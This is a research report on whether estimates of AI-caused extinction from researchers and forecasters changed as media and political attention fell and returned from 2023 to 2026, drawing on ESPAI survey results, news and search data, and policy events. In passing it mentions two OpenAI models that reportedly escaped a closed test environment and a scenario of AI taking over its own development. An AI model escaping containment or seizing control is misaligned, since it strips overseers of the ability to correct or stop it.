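# Whether Expert and Forecaster Estimates of AI Catastrophe Fell as Attention Declined, 2023 to 2026

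## The question and what would answer it

Some AI researchers and company heads believe that AI systems may kill most or all of humanity, or permanently end human control over the future. Many of them attach a probability to this, informally called "p(doom)". Several research groups collect such estimates more formally from machine learning researchers, experienced forecasters and the general public. Warnings of this kind were widespread in 2023, faded from politics and much commentary in 2024 and early 2025, and returned in 2026. This report investigates whether the probabilities changed too.

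Many people noticed that attention to AI catastrophe was fading, and some took this as evidence against the warnings. In May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described the extinction scenarios as looking "increasingly far-fetched" now that the public had experienced the limits of real AI tools. In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) applauded it the same month. Others only noted the silence. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said that "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Six months later, Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some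 researchers* (2026) told a mainstream news audience that some industry insiders think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

People stop talking about a danger when they decide it isn't real, but they also stop when they get bored, when an election draws their attention away, or when raising the subject starts to hurt them.

### Attention, concern and estimate

Attention is how prominent a subject is in news, searches, speeches and people's minds, which is different from what people believe about it. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared the issues that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as important during the 1968 presidential campaign with the coverage those voters were getting, and found a correlation of 0.967 for major stories. They measured which issues voters thought important, and allowed that coverage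 might have little effect on the opinions people held on those issues. By the same logic, someone can stop thinking about AI extinction for a year and still give a pollster the same probability as before.

Concern is a stated level of worry, which mixes how likely an event seems, how bad it would be and how the thought of it feels. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found that worry and perceived risk correlate only weakly, even when people rate both for the same hazard. The link may sometimes be stronger, since worry depended largely on people's probability judgments in the research behind *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2002). A drop in worry is therefore only weak evidence that estimates dropped.

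An estimate is a probability for a defined outcome by a defined date, and it can differ greatly from how worried the person feels. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls working on the subject for years while intellectually convinced of the risk but still expecting normality at a gut level. He might have sounded like a sceptic if asked how worried he was, but not if asked for a probability.

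### What each explanation predicts

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe might follow attention because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) extends this heuristic into a social theory. People with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, which makes the belief more visible and therefore more plausible to the next person. If estimates of AI catastrophe work this way, they should rise in 2023, fall in 2024 as coverage thins, and recover in 2026.

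Kuran and Sunstein also note that some people go along with the prevailing view only to protect their reputations. Public statements can then change a lot while private estimates stay the same. This is a good reason to trust anonymous answers over op-eds and podcast appearances.

Alternatively, estimates may have little to do with coverage, in which case they would stay level or move with what AI systems can do. Carlsmith described the second pattern in 2023, in which people try a new model, find it better than they expected, and get more worried. AI systems kept improving through 2024 and early 2025, so the estimates of anyone reacting to capabilities should have held steady or risen as attention declined.

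The remaining explanation is that attention declined because informed people reassessed the danger and found it smaller. If this is right, their estimates must have fallen before the coverage did or along with it, and the people who lowered them must be able to say why. Sacks did give reasons in the post that Marginal Revolution quoted. He said the fear rested on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. Instead, he saw a cluster of models with similar scores, whose makers kept overtaking one another. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar but broader argument that the extinction thesis requires things like sustained self-improvement and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, none of which had appeared by 2025.

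How much an absence like that should change someone's estimate depends on when they expected warning signs, so two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what it implies. Suppose someone put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She thought there was a 90% chance of seeing no signs by 2025 even if the world was heading for catastrophe, and she was certain of seeing none if it was safe. After seeing none, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If she had instead put that 90% chance at 20%, because she expected early and obvious signs, her estimate should fall to about 2%.

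A reassessment also requires people to have changed their minds. Someone who always put the risk near zero and says in 2025 that events have vindicated him hasn't reassessed anything. Meanwhile, several of the most prominent people worried about AI, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, explained why they were still worried in the interviews introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

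Finally, estimates that fell for a reason shouldn't rise again merely because media coverage does, though they can rise if there is a new reason. Sacks wrote that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change", Axios reported, and someone who became less worried because the leading models were close in capability should reconsider if one company pulls ahead.

| If this is right | 2023 | 2024 and early 2025 | 2026 |
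|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates follow attention | Rise | Fall | Recover |
| Estimates are independent of attention | Level, or up with capabilities | Level, or up with capabilities | Level, or up with capabilities |
| The decline was a reassessment | No firm prediction | Informed estimates fall, no later than coverage, for stated reasons | Stay down unless new evidence arrives |

The most useful evidence on whether estimates follow attention or capabilities comes from 2024, when attention fell while capabilities kept rising. Both rose in 2023 and 2026, so a rise in estimates in either year could come from people following the news or from people testing the models. A study that surveyed people only in 2023 and 2026 can't distinguish these explanations, however carefully it was designed. If estimates did fall in 2024, the timing alone won't show whether people reassessed the risk or lost interest.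 Answering that requires knowing the reasons they gave and how the same people responded when attention rose again in 2026.

A rise, a fall and another rise in people's estimates don't prove that headlines were swaying them. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay gave the relevant bounds. If a person's estimate already takes account of everything she might learn, then from 20% her chance of ever reaching 30% is at most two in three, because a two-thirds chance of 30% already accounts for the whole 20%. From 30%, her chance of dropping back to 20% is at most seven in eight. The probability of going up, down and up again is therefore at most 2/3 × 7/8 × 2/3, or about 39%, so a sensible person's estimate could move that way. Ten full swings up and down would have a probability under half a percent.

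### Outcome, deadline and conditions

Estimates can be compared only if they refer to the same outcome and timeframe, and often they don't. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people who quote a p(doom) often give no timeframe, and that they mean different things by "doom".

The outcomes differ in kind as well as size. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity never recovers its potential. Forecasting studies usually define an AI catastrophe by a death count, as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Extinction means everyone dies. Disempowerment means humanity permanently loses control of its future, which needn't involve any deaths.

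These categories overlap only partly. A pandemic engineered with AI help that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but humans would still be in charge. A world where AI systems ran everything and nobody could remove them, but everyone was comfortable, would count as disempowerment but not as a catastrophe measured by deaths. Even extinction would fail the five-year test if it happened slowly enough. A person's estimates of catastrophe and disempowerment could therefore move in opposite directions if she became more worried about engineered pandemics and less worried about losing control.

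An estimate with a fixed deadline can fall as the deadline gets closer, even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind about the risk. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each year, given that none has happened before. In 2023 she would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 24%. In 2026 she would put it at 21%, because three of those years have passed. If she had been asked about the next 27 years both times, she would have said 24% both times.

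Some estimates are also conditional, and these can't be compared directly with overall estimates. Say a forecaster gives a 30% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. If a series of impressive models then persuades her that rapid progress is 60% likely, her overall estimate rises to 6.4%, although she thinks rapid progress would be no more dangerous than before. Anyone who compared her old 3.7% with her conditional 10% would report an increase that never happened. Conditional questions are still useful because they help show whether people changed their view of how dangerous rapid progress would be or only of how likely it is.

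### Median and mean

Most studies summarize people's answers with one figure, and the choice of figure matters a lot here because a few answers are much higher than the rest. Suppose nine people say 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 69%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by nine, is 15%, three times the median.

The mean and median also respond to changes in different people's answers. If the person at 69% lowers their estimate to 24%, the mean falls from 15% to 10% and the median stays the same. If the person at 5% goes to 3%, the median falls by two fifths while the mean barely moves. A newspaper that quotes a mean from one year and a median from the next can report a large fall in expert estimates when none of them changed. Answers also cluster at round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10%, so a median at the edge of one cluster can jump to the next when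 a few people answer differently.

### Who answered

A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time, while a panel asks the same people again. Only a panel shows directly whether anyone changed their mind. A cross-section can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows.

The median estimate in a survey can halve even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and half at 5%. In 2023 a survey team emails all of them. The subject is in the news and the more worried half are keen to be heard, so 300 of them reply, compared with 200 from the other half. The median reply is 10%. A year later the team emails everyone again, with no record of who replied before. The more worried half have tired of the topic and only 200 of them reply, compared with 300 from the other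 half. The median is now 5%, though the mean has fallen only from 8% to 7%.

A bigger survey wouldn't correct for nonresponse. With 10,000 researchers and the same response rates, the medians would again be 10% and 5%. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make the general point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that collecting more data in the same way doesn't solve nonresponse. Researchers need either a different kind of data about the people who didn't respond or a credible assumption about them.

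Something very similar has happened in election polling. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) ran a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election and could follow the same people from day to day. After Barack Obama's poor first debate, his support seemed to drop by six points in four days. Once they adjusted for the party each person had named when first joining the poll, the drop was two or three points. The rest of the apparent drop came mostly from Democrats being less inclined to answer polls for about two weeks, rather than from Democrats switching sides. AI researchers' willingness to answer a survey on extinction could plausibly shift in the same way, which could raise or lower the average estimate.

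Panels, however, become less representative of a field as they age. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) notes that a panel of voters is least likely to have recruited the newest members of a coalition. Many people have entered AI since 2022, and a panel recruited that year includes none of them. Its members' views could hold steady while the field's average opinion moved a long way because the newcomers arrived with different views.

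## How far attention fell, and when it returned

Commentators in 2024 and 2025 mostly assumed that people were losing interest in the risk of human extinction from AI. Some measures of attention fell, but coverage of AI risk in general kept growing. It is hard to establish whether the number of news stories about extinction in particular rose or fell.

### The rise in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, argued in TIME that six months wasn't nearly enough and that the world should shut such projects down. Hinton left Google at the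 start of May to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* opens with a June TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted. Politicians were listening too. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile history of the movement by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, says Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke at the US Congress's AI Insight Forum and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, addressed the House of Lords about extinction.

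President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. By then, some people were complaining that the focus on extinction drew attention away from other concerns about AI. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October that it was diverting money and legislators' attention from existing harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar complaint about speculative predictions in November.

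Press coverage of AI had grown sharply. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The sites published 132 such articles a month before the release and 842 a month after it. The share with at least one danger-related expression, a category that included crime and deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that the number of articles with such expressions rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

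Much of that danger was unrelated to extinction. Two annotators read 400 of the sentences containing danger-related language, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Most of the increase seems to have come from fraud, cheating and other specific abuses. Broad or unspecified threats, which would probably include vague warnings about humanity's future, rose from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

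The articles also stop on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so Ryazanov and colleagues measured the rise in coverage before the peak but missed nearly all of the coverage that the statement set off. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the rise may have been somewhat smaller than it looks.

In Sweden, the extinction debate was a minor part of the boom in AI coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles on AI by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, those about long-term risks increased modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk.

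### Commentators call the end of the debate

Axios declared the "doomers" beaten in May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. He was the last influential leader there known to question Sam Altman's push to release AI quickly. The article was mainly about who held power in Silicon Valley. It described an industry where people who thought any slowdown would be a crime controlled the money, and where Elon Musk, who had once been worried himself, was spending billions on his own AI company. Axios also wrote that the catastrophe "could still happen".

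The same article also described the defeat of the AI ethicists, who had warned about bias and misinformation. Axios thought these dangers had grown since ChatGPT, but the companies had sidelined the ethicists anyway. By Axios' account, then, a group could lose the argument inside the industry while events supported its warnings, so the doomers' defeat is poor evidence that their fears had become less plausible.

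Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2024 that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down", though one reader commented, "If anything, it's higher than it was." Weiss-Blatt put the peak in 2024 rather than 2023. In 2024 campaigners asked for more than they had before, including licences for AI developers, bans on openly released models above a certain size and, in one proposal, a twenty-year pause. Her evidence for the fall was political: second thoughts about the EU's AI Act, the defeat of a Californian bill and the views of the incoming Trump administration. She did not count articles or searches, and she thought the real reckoning was still to come.

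The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, attributed a backlash in public debate to the continued absence of any dystopian superintelligence. If that is right, attention declined because people reassessed the risk. The foundation's main evidence of a backlash was that the Paris summit of early 2025 had "Action" in its title where the 2023 summit had "Safety". But governments choose summit names for many reasons, and the foundation offered no evidence that anyone who feared superintelligence in 2023 had stopped fearing it.

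### News coverage

AI risk as a whole didn't fade from the news. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles published from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one term from a list of AI words and one from a list of risk words. Their share rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen describes a clear upward trend, with an especially sharp increase after 2022.

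But little of this coverage seems to have concerned extinction. Shen used a statistical method that groups articles by vocabulary to find 18 recurring stories, dropped four that weren't clearly about AI risk, and matched the rest to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks. This produced a usable daily series for only four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The category for the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, where a loss of control would most naturally belong, wasn't one of them. The labels can also mislead, since the biggest peaks in "misinformation" came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act.

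Mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports also rose, and these yearly figures cover the period when attention supposedly declined. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found such mentions in 2.8% of reports from 2020, 9.8% from 2023, 30.4% from 2024 and 41.2% from 2025. Incomplete figures for 2026 suggest a further rise. Because annual reports are written after the year they cover, some of the jump in 2024 may be a late response to 2023, but that can't explain the increase in 2025. However, companies that warn shareholders about AI are usually worried about competitors, lawsuits or cyberattacks, and their directors may have no view on extinction.

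The best measure of attention here would be a monthly count of articles about extinction from 2023 onwards. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles on AI published by national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list and categorize the negative effects described in each. Of the 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described some negative effect, 7.24% (about 1,180) mentioned an existential risk, a category that included human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI systems acting against human interests. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal or rights-related risks in 32.9%.

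Existential risk was thus a small part of the coverage of AI's harms, even in a period that included the peak. It was a smaller part of all AI coverage, since those 1,180 articles were under 3% of a collection of 42,853. Its share was slightly higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

Allaham and colleagues pooled articles from the whole period, so their 7.24% can't be used to tell whether coverage of extinction peaked in mid-2023 and then fell, or never changed. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading nearly three quarters of the articles they had selected. The missing articles are unlikely to be a random selection, since paywalls are common among large newspapers. The model was also fairly unreliable at telling categories apart, though existential risk was one of six categories where it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had identified.

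A monthly series would still need careful reading, because the share of AI articles that mention extinction can fall while the number rises. Suppose newspapers print 800 articles about AI in one month of 2023, and 80 of them mention extinction. A year later they print 2,000 in a month, and 120 mention extinction. The share has fallen from 10% to 6%, so someone following AI news would feel that the subject had faded. But the number of extinction stories has risen by 50%, and a person who reads all of them would have more to read. Either change might affect people's estimates through the availability heuristic.

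AI coverage grew, so extinction's share of it could easily have fallen after 2023 simply because there was so much else to report, from chip exports to homework. Shen's articles end in December 2025, so they don't cover the return of attention either.

### Searches

Google Trends reports an index of search interest, not a count of searches. The index sets the busiest moment for the most popular term in the comparison to 100 and scales every other value to it, so a rare term's popularity can halve without a visible change. If "AI extinction" fell from 0.8% to 0.4% of the peak for "ChatGPT", a chart of both terms would show it as "less than 1" throughout.

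The best evidence of an early decline comes from Google search data that begin in January 2022. Interest in AI existential risk and in well-known advocates of AI safety rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and was falling back towards its earlier level before the end of that year, long before Axios or Weiss-Blatt remarked on the change. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring than before it, so people hadn't lost interest in AI's problems in general.

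Each value in these standardised series is the distance from the term's own average, in units of its usual variation. The series therefore show when searches fell, which matters more here, but not by how many. The decline began in 2023, when the latest thing people had learned about AI was how good GPT-4 was. An informed reassessment of the risk would have had to happen very quickly to cause this decline. Public interest in most news stories fades within weeks, so boredom seems the likelier explanation for this part of the fall.

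*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that there was hardly any public interest to lose, because searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. This is compatible with the earlier peak, since a term can triple in popularity and still be rare, and people who had just read about Hinton may have searched for his name instead. Trippenbach and colleagues were also arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, so a finding of low interest in extinction suited them. But if they are even roughly right, the excitement of 2023 was largely among journalists, politicians and people already interested in AI.

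By contrast, searches for the broader terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" grew steadily in 2025, while governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of their institutions. Searches for both terms also jumped on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks, and dropped straight back to the earlier trend on 2 August. Automated searches or a change in Google's methods would fit this pattern better than public interest, which rarely starts and stops so abruptly. A European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems might have prompted many officials and lawyers to search for these terms, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and was due to run for only about six weeks. Comparing July 2025 with July 2024 using these terms would therefore show a surge in concern that may never have happened.

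Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, as Trippenbach and colleagues also found, and then rose when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. The first clear revival of public interest in controlling AI therefore came from harm to individual teenagers, and it is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Politics

Political attention fell later than searches did, and its decline is much easier to see. It began in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener with support from AI safety groups, would have made the developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. Newsom said that regulation needed a firmer basis in evidence. In December a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives advised Congress against undue burdens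 where there was no "clear, demonstrable risk". Techdirt took that wording as a sign of the new political mood.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three weeks later the Paris summit met as the AI Action Summit, where US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the US turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

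Each of these is weaker evidence of fading interest in catastrophe than it first appears. A bill aimed specifically at catastrophic harm passed both houses of California's legislature, which no such bill had done in 2023, and its opponents defeated it because they were paying attention. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and revoking it removed the provisions on all of them. The renamed institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit, so catastrophic risks may have become a larger part of its work.

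The people in office had also changed, as Britain elected a new government in July 2024 and the United States elected one that November. Different politicians signed and revoked the order, so the reversal in Washington could have happened without any official changing their mind about AI, just as survey results can change because different researchers were sampled. Political decisions also have no natural unit to count, so we can reasonably say that the risk had lost its place on the US government's agenda by early 2025, but not that political attention had fallen by some percentage. Unprompted public awareness of the danger rose over these years.

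### The return

The subject resurfaced briefly in April 2025, when a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and humans may lose control within a few years. Trippenbach and colleagues say the scenario got short-term media attention but did not engage the wider public. Even so, early in 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that everyone had stopped talking about the end of the world.

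A rough comparison comes from three AI researchers who left their companies with a public warning, each on X. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, and got about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his post passed 100 million within days. These are the figures in Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the count above 115 million by Wednesday 9 September, when Coxon's post was about a day old. (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the post to the Tuesday, though the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives the 9th.)

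The first two figures suggest that a warning from inside an AI company reached fewer people in early 2026 than in the spring of 2024. The evidence is thin, because Leike was better known than Sharma, his total had longer to build up, and X can change what it shows people at any time. A view is one appearance on a screen, so 100 million views could come from far fewer than 100 million people, although Lichtenberg at one point treats the two as the same. But no plausible correction would remove a hundredfold difference between Sharma and Coxon.

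In July 2026, before Coxon's post, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Counting this letter and the earlier departures, Lichtenberg says insiders had said roughly what Coxon said at least four times since 2023, often from more senior positions.

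He attributes the difference to AI's worsening reputation. Three organisations that tracked American opinion found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of people in two polls opposed having one built locally. Republican and Democratic governors who had courted the industry were trying to restrict it. When Hinton gave his warning in 2023, the public was mostly astonished by AI, whereas Coxon's audience already resented the companies he was criticising. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, similarly described a resignation that looked routine but came in a new environment, and added that fear is the simplest story to sell.

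If that is right, concern about electricity bills helped to put extinction back in the headlines. People who gave Coxon more attention because they were angry about a data centre had learned nothing new about whether AI would kill them. But there was also a better reason to listen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account, and two other safety researchers at the company echoed it. Their support was evidence of what informed people thought, and earlier warnings had less support of this kind.

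Lichtenberg raises the possibility that Coxon's post set off an availability cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was correct. View counts also can't distinguish an availability cascade from another kind. If many people had privately feared extinction for years but kept quiet because it sounded eccentric, each person who spoke up would have made it easier for the next. An availability cascade should have raised the public's estimates in September 2026, but if people were only voicing fears they already had, those estimates could have stayed the same.

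The surge reached politicians within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown themselves, which drew more attention, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #81* (2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By 13 October, six AI companies had also signed an accord with the White House, which was that day's headline in Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

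Their newsletter belongs to the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, which has a motive to notice signs that the public is listening. But critics of the coverage agreed about its scale. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software was about to kill everybody, a complaint that the coverage in 2025 would not have prompted. He thought the industry had talked journalists into the story, and that it distracted them from the ways careless use of today's AI could actually kill people.

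Interest lasted at least into November. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement on the risks the company was taking. The statement has gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same issue covered new lawsuits against AI companies over the danger of losing control of their systems.

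### Peak, decline and return

The measures of attention changed direction at different times, so dividing them into periods takes some judgement. Searches for existential risk were already falling while governments prepared for the Bletchley summit. Politicians in Washington paid the least attention to the subject in the first half of 2025, when searches for AI safety were growing. Where the measures differ, the dates below are based on attention to extinction and loss of control, and they exclude the general rise in coverage of AI risk.

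| Period | Dates | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | March to early November 2023 | GPT-4, the open letters, Hinton's departure, the extinction statement, Bletchley |
| Decline | Mid-November 2023 to August 2025 | Lower search interest, the SB 1047 veto, the revoked order, the Paris summit, the renamed institutes |
| Transition | September 2025 to June 2026 | More interest in regulating AI and more hostility to data centres, but a small audience for warnings of extinction |
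| Return | July 2026 onwards, with a surge from 8 September | The employees' letter, Coxon's resignation, the White House accord |

The transition is the hardest period to use. Someone who raised her estimate of extinction in March 2026 could have been responding to a general souring on AI, to better models or to neither, and the level of attention to extinction doesn't clearly predict how her estimate would change. Autumn 2023 is also difficult because governments and newspapers were still talking about extinction while the public had started to lose interest. A survey from those months was therefore taken at peak attention for people who follow AI policy, but perhaps not for anyone else. The sharpest contrast is between the middle of 2023 and the year from mid-2024 to mid-2025. To study the return of attention, an estimate from August 2026 and another from October would be more useful than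 any collected earlier in the year, because Coxon's post appeared between them.

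## Surveys of machine learning researchers

The widely quoted claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey is a repeated cross-section, with almost the same questions in each round. Its available results cover the periods before and during the 2023 surge of attention, but the 2024 results, which would cover the decline, were still unavailable in mid-2026.

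### How the survey works

AI Impacts emails its survey to people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and in 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Recipients don't need to know anything about AI risk, so they can include someone who helped write one paper on image compression as well as someone who works on AI safety full time.

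The 2023 invitation email described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because people who worry about extinction might be keener to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts also tested whether payment raised the response rate by offering $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. Those offered money were much more likely to respond, and AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the emails reached 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

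To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions. It also words some questions in several ways to see how much the wording matters. Every respondent gets a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to assume that such AI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", where the example is that people flourish more and more, to "extremely bad", where the example is extinction.

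Near the end of the 2023 survey, each person got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. About half were asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter got a version that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter got the first question with "within the next 100 years" added, a version AI Impacts hadn't used before.

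The 2016 results below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022). Results for the two later rounds come from the journal paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and its preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources' comparisons between rounds.

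| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
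| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### Estimates didn't rise with attention

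The 2022 round closed at the start of August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 round closed on 24 October, eight days before the Bletchley summit opened. Almost all of the rise in attention came between the two rounds, so researchers' estimates should have risen if they followed attention. But none of the medians moved, and no mean rose by more than half a point.

Few people answered the extinction questions in 2022, so the surveys could still have missed a modest change. Across the two questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the combined mean fell by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. The mean could therefore have risen from 16% to 19% without being detected, but a doubling would have been obvious.

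Answers to questions about timing did change. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for a 50% chance that machines could do every human job moved from 2164 to 2116. The survey could therefore detect a large shift in opinion. Researchers expected human-level AI much sooner after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they didn't expect worse outcomes from it.

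The "extremely bad" question tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive eventually, so a researcher who moves its arrival from 2060 to 2047 has no need to change her answer. The broadest extinction question has no deadline either. Earlier arrival should matter most for the version limited to 100 years, but AI Impacts didn't ask that one in 2022. Some people think AI is more dangerous if it comes sooner, because there is less time to prepare, but the answers show little sign of this.

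Researchers' outlook had changed more in the years before 2022, when newspapers were paying little attention to extinction. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to nearly 70% over the same years and stayed there in 2023.

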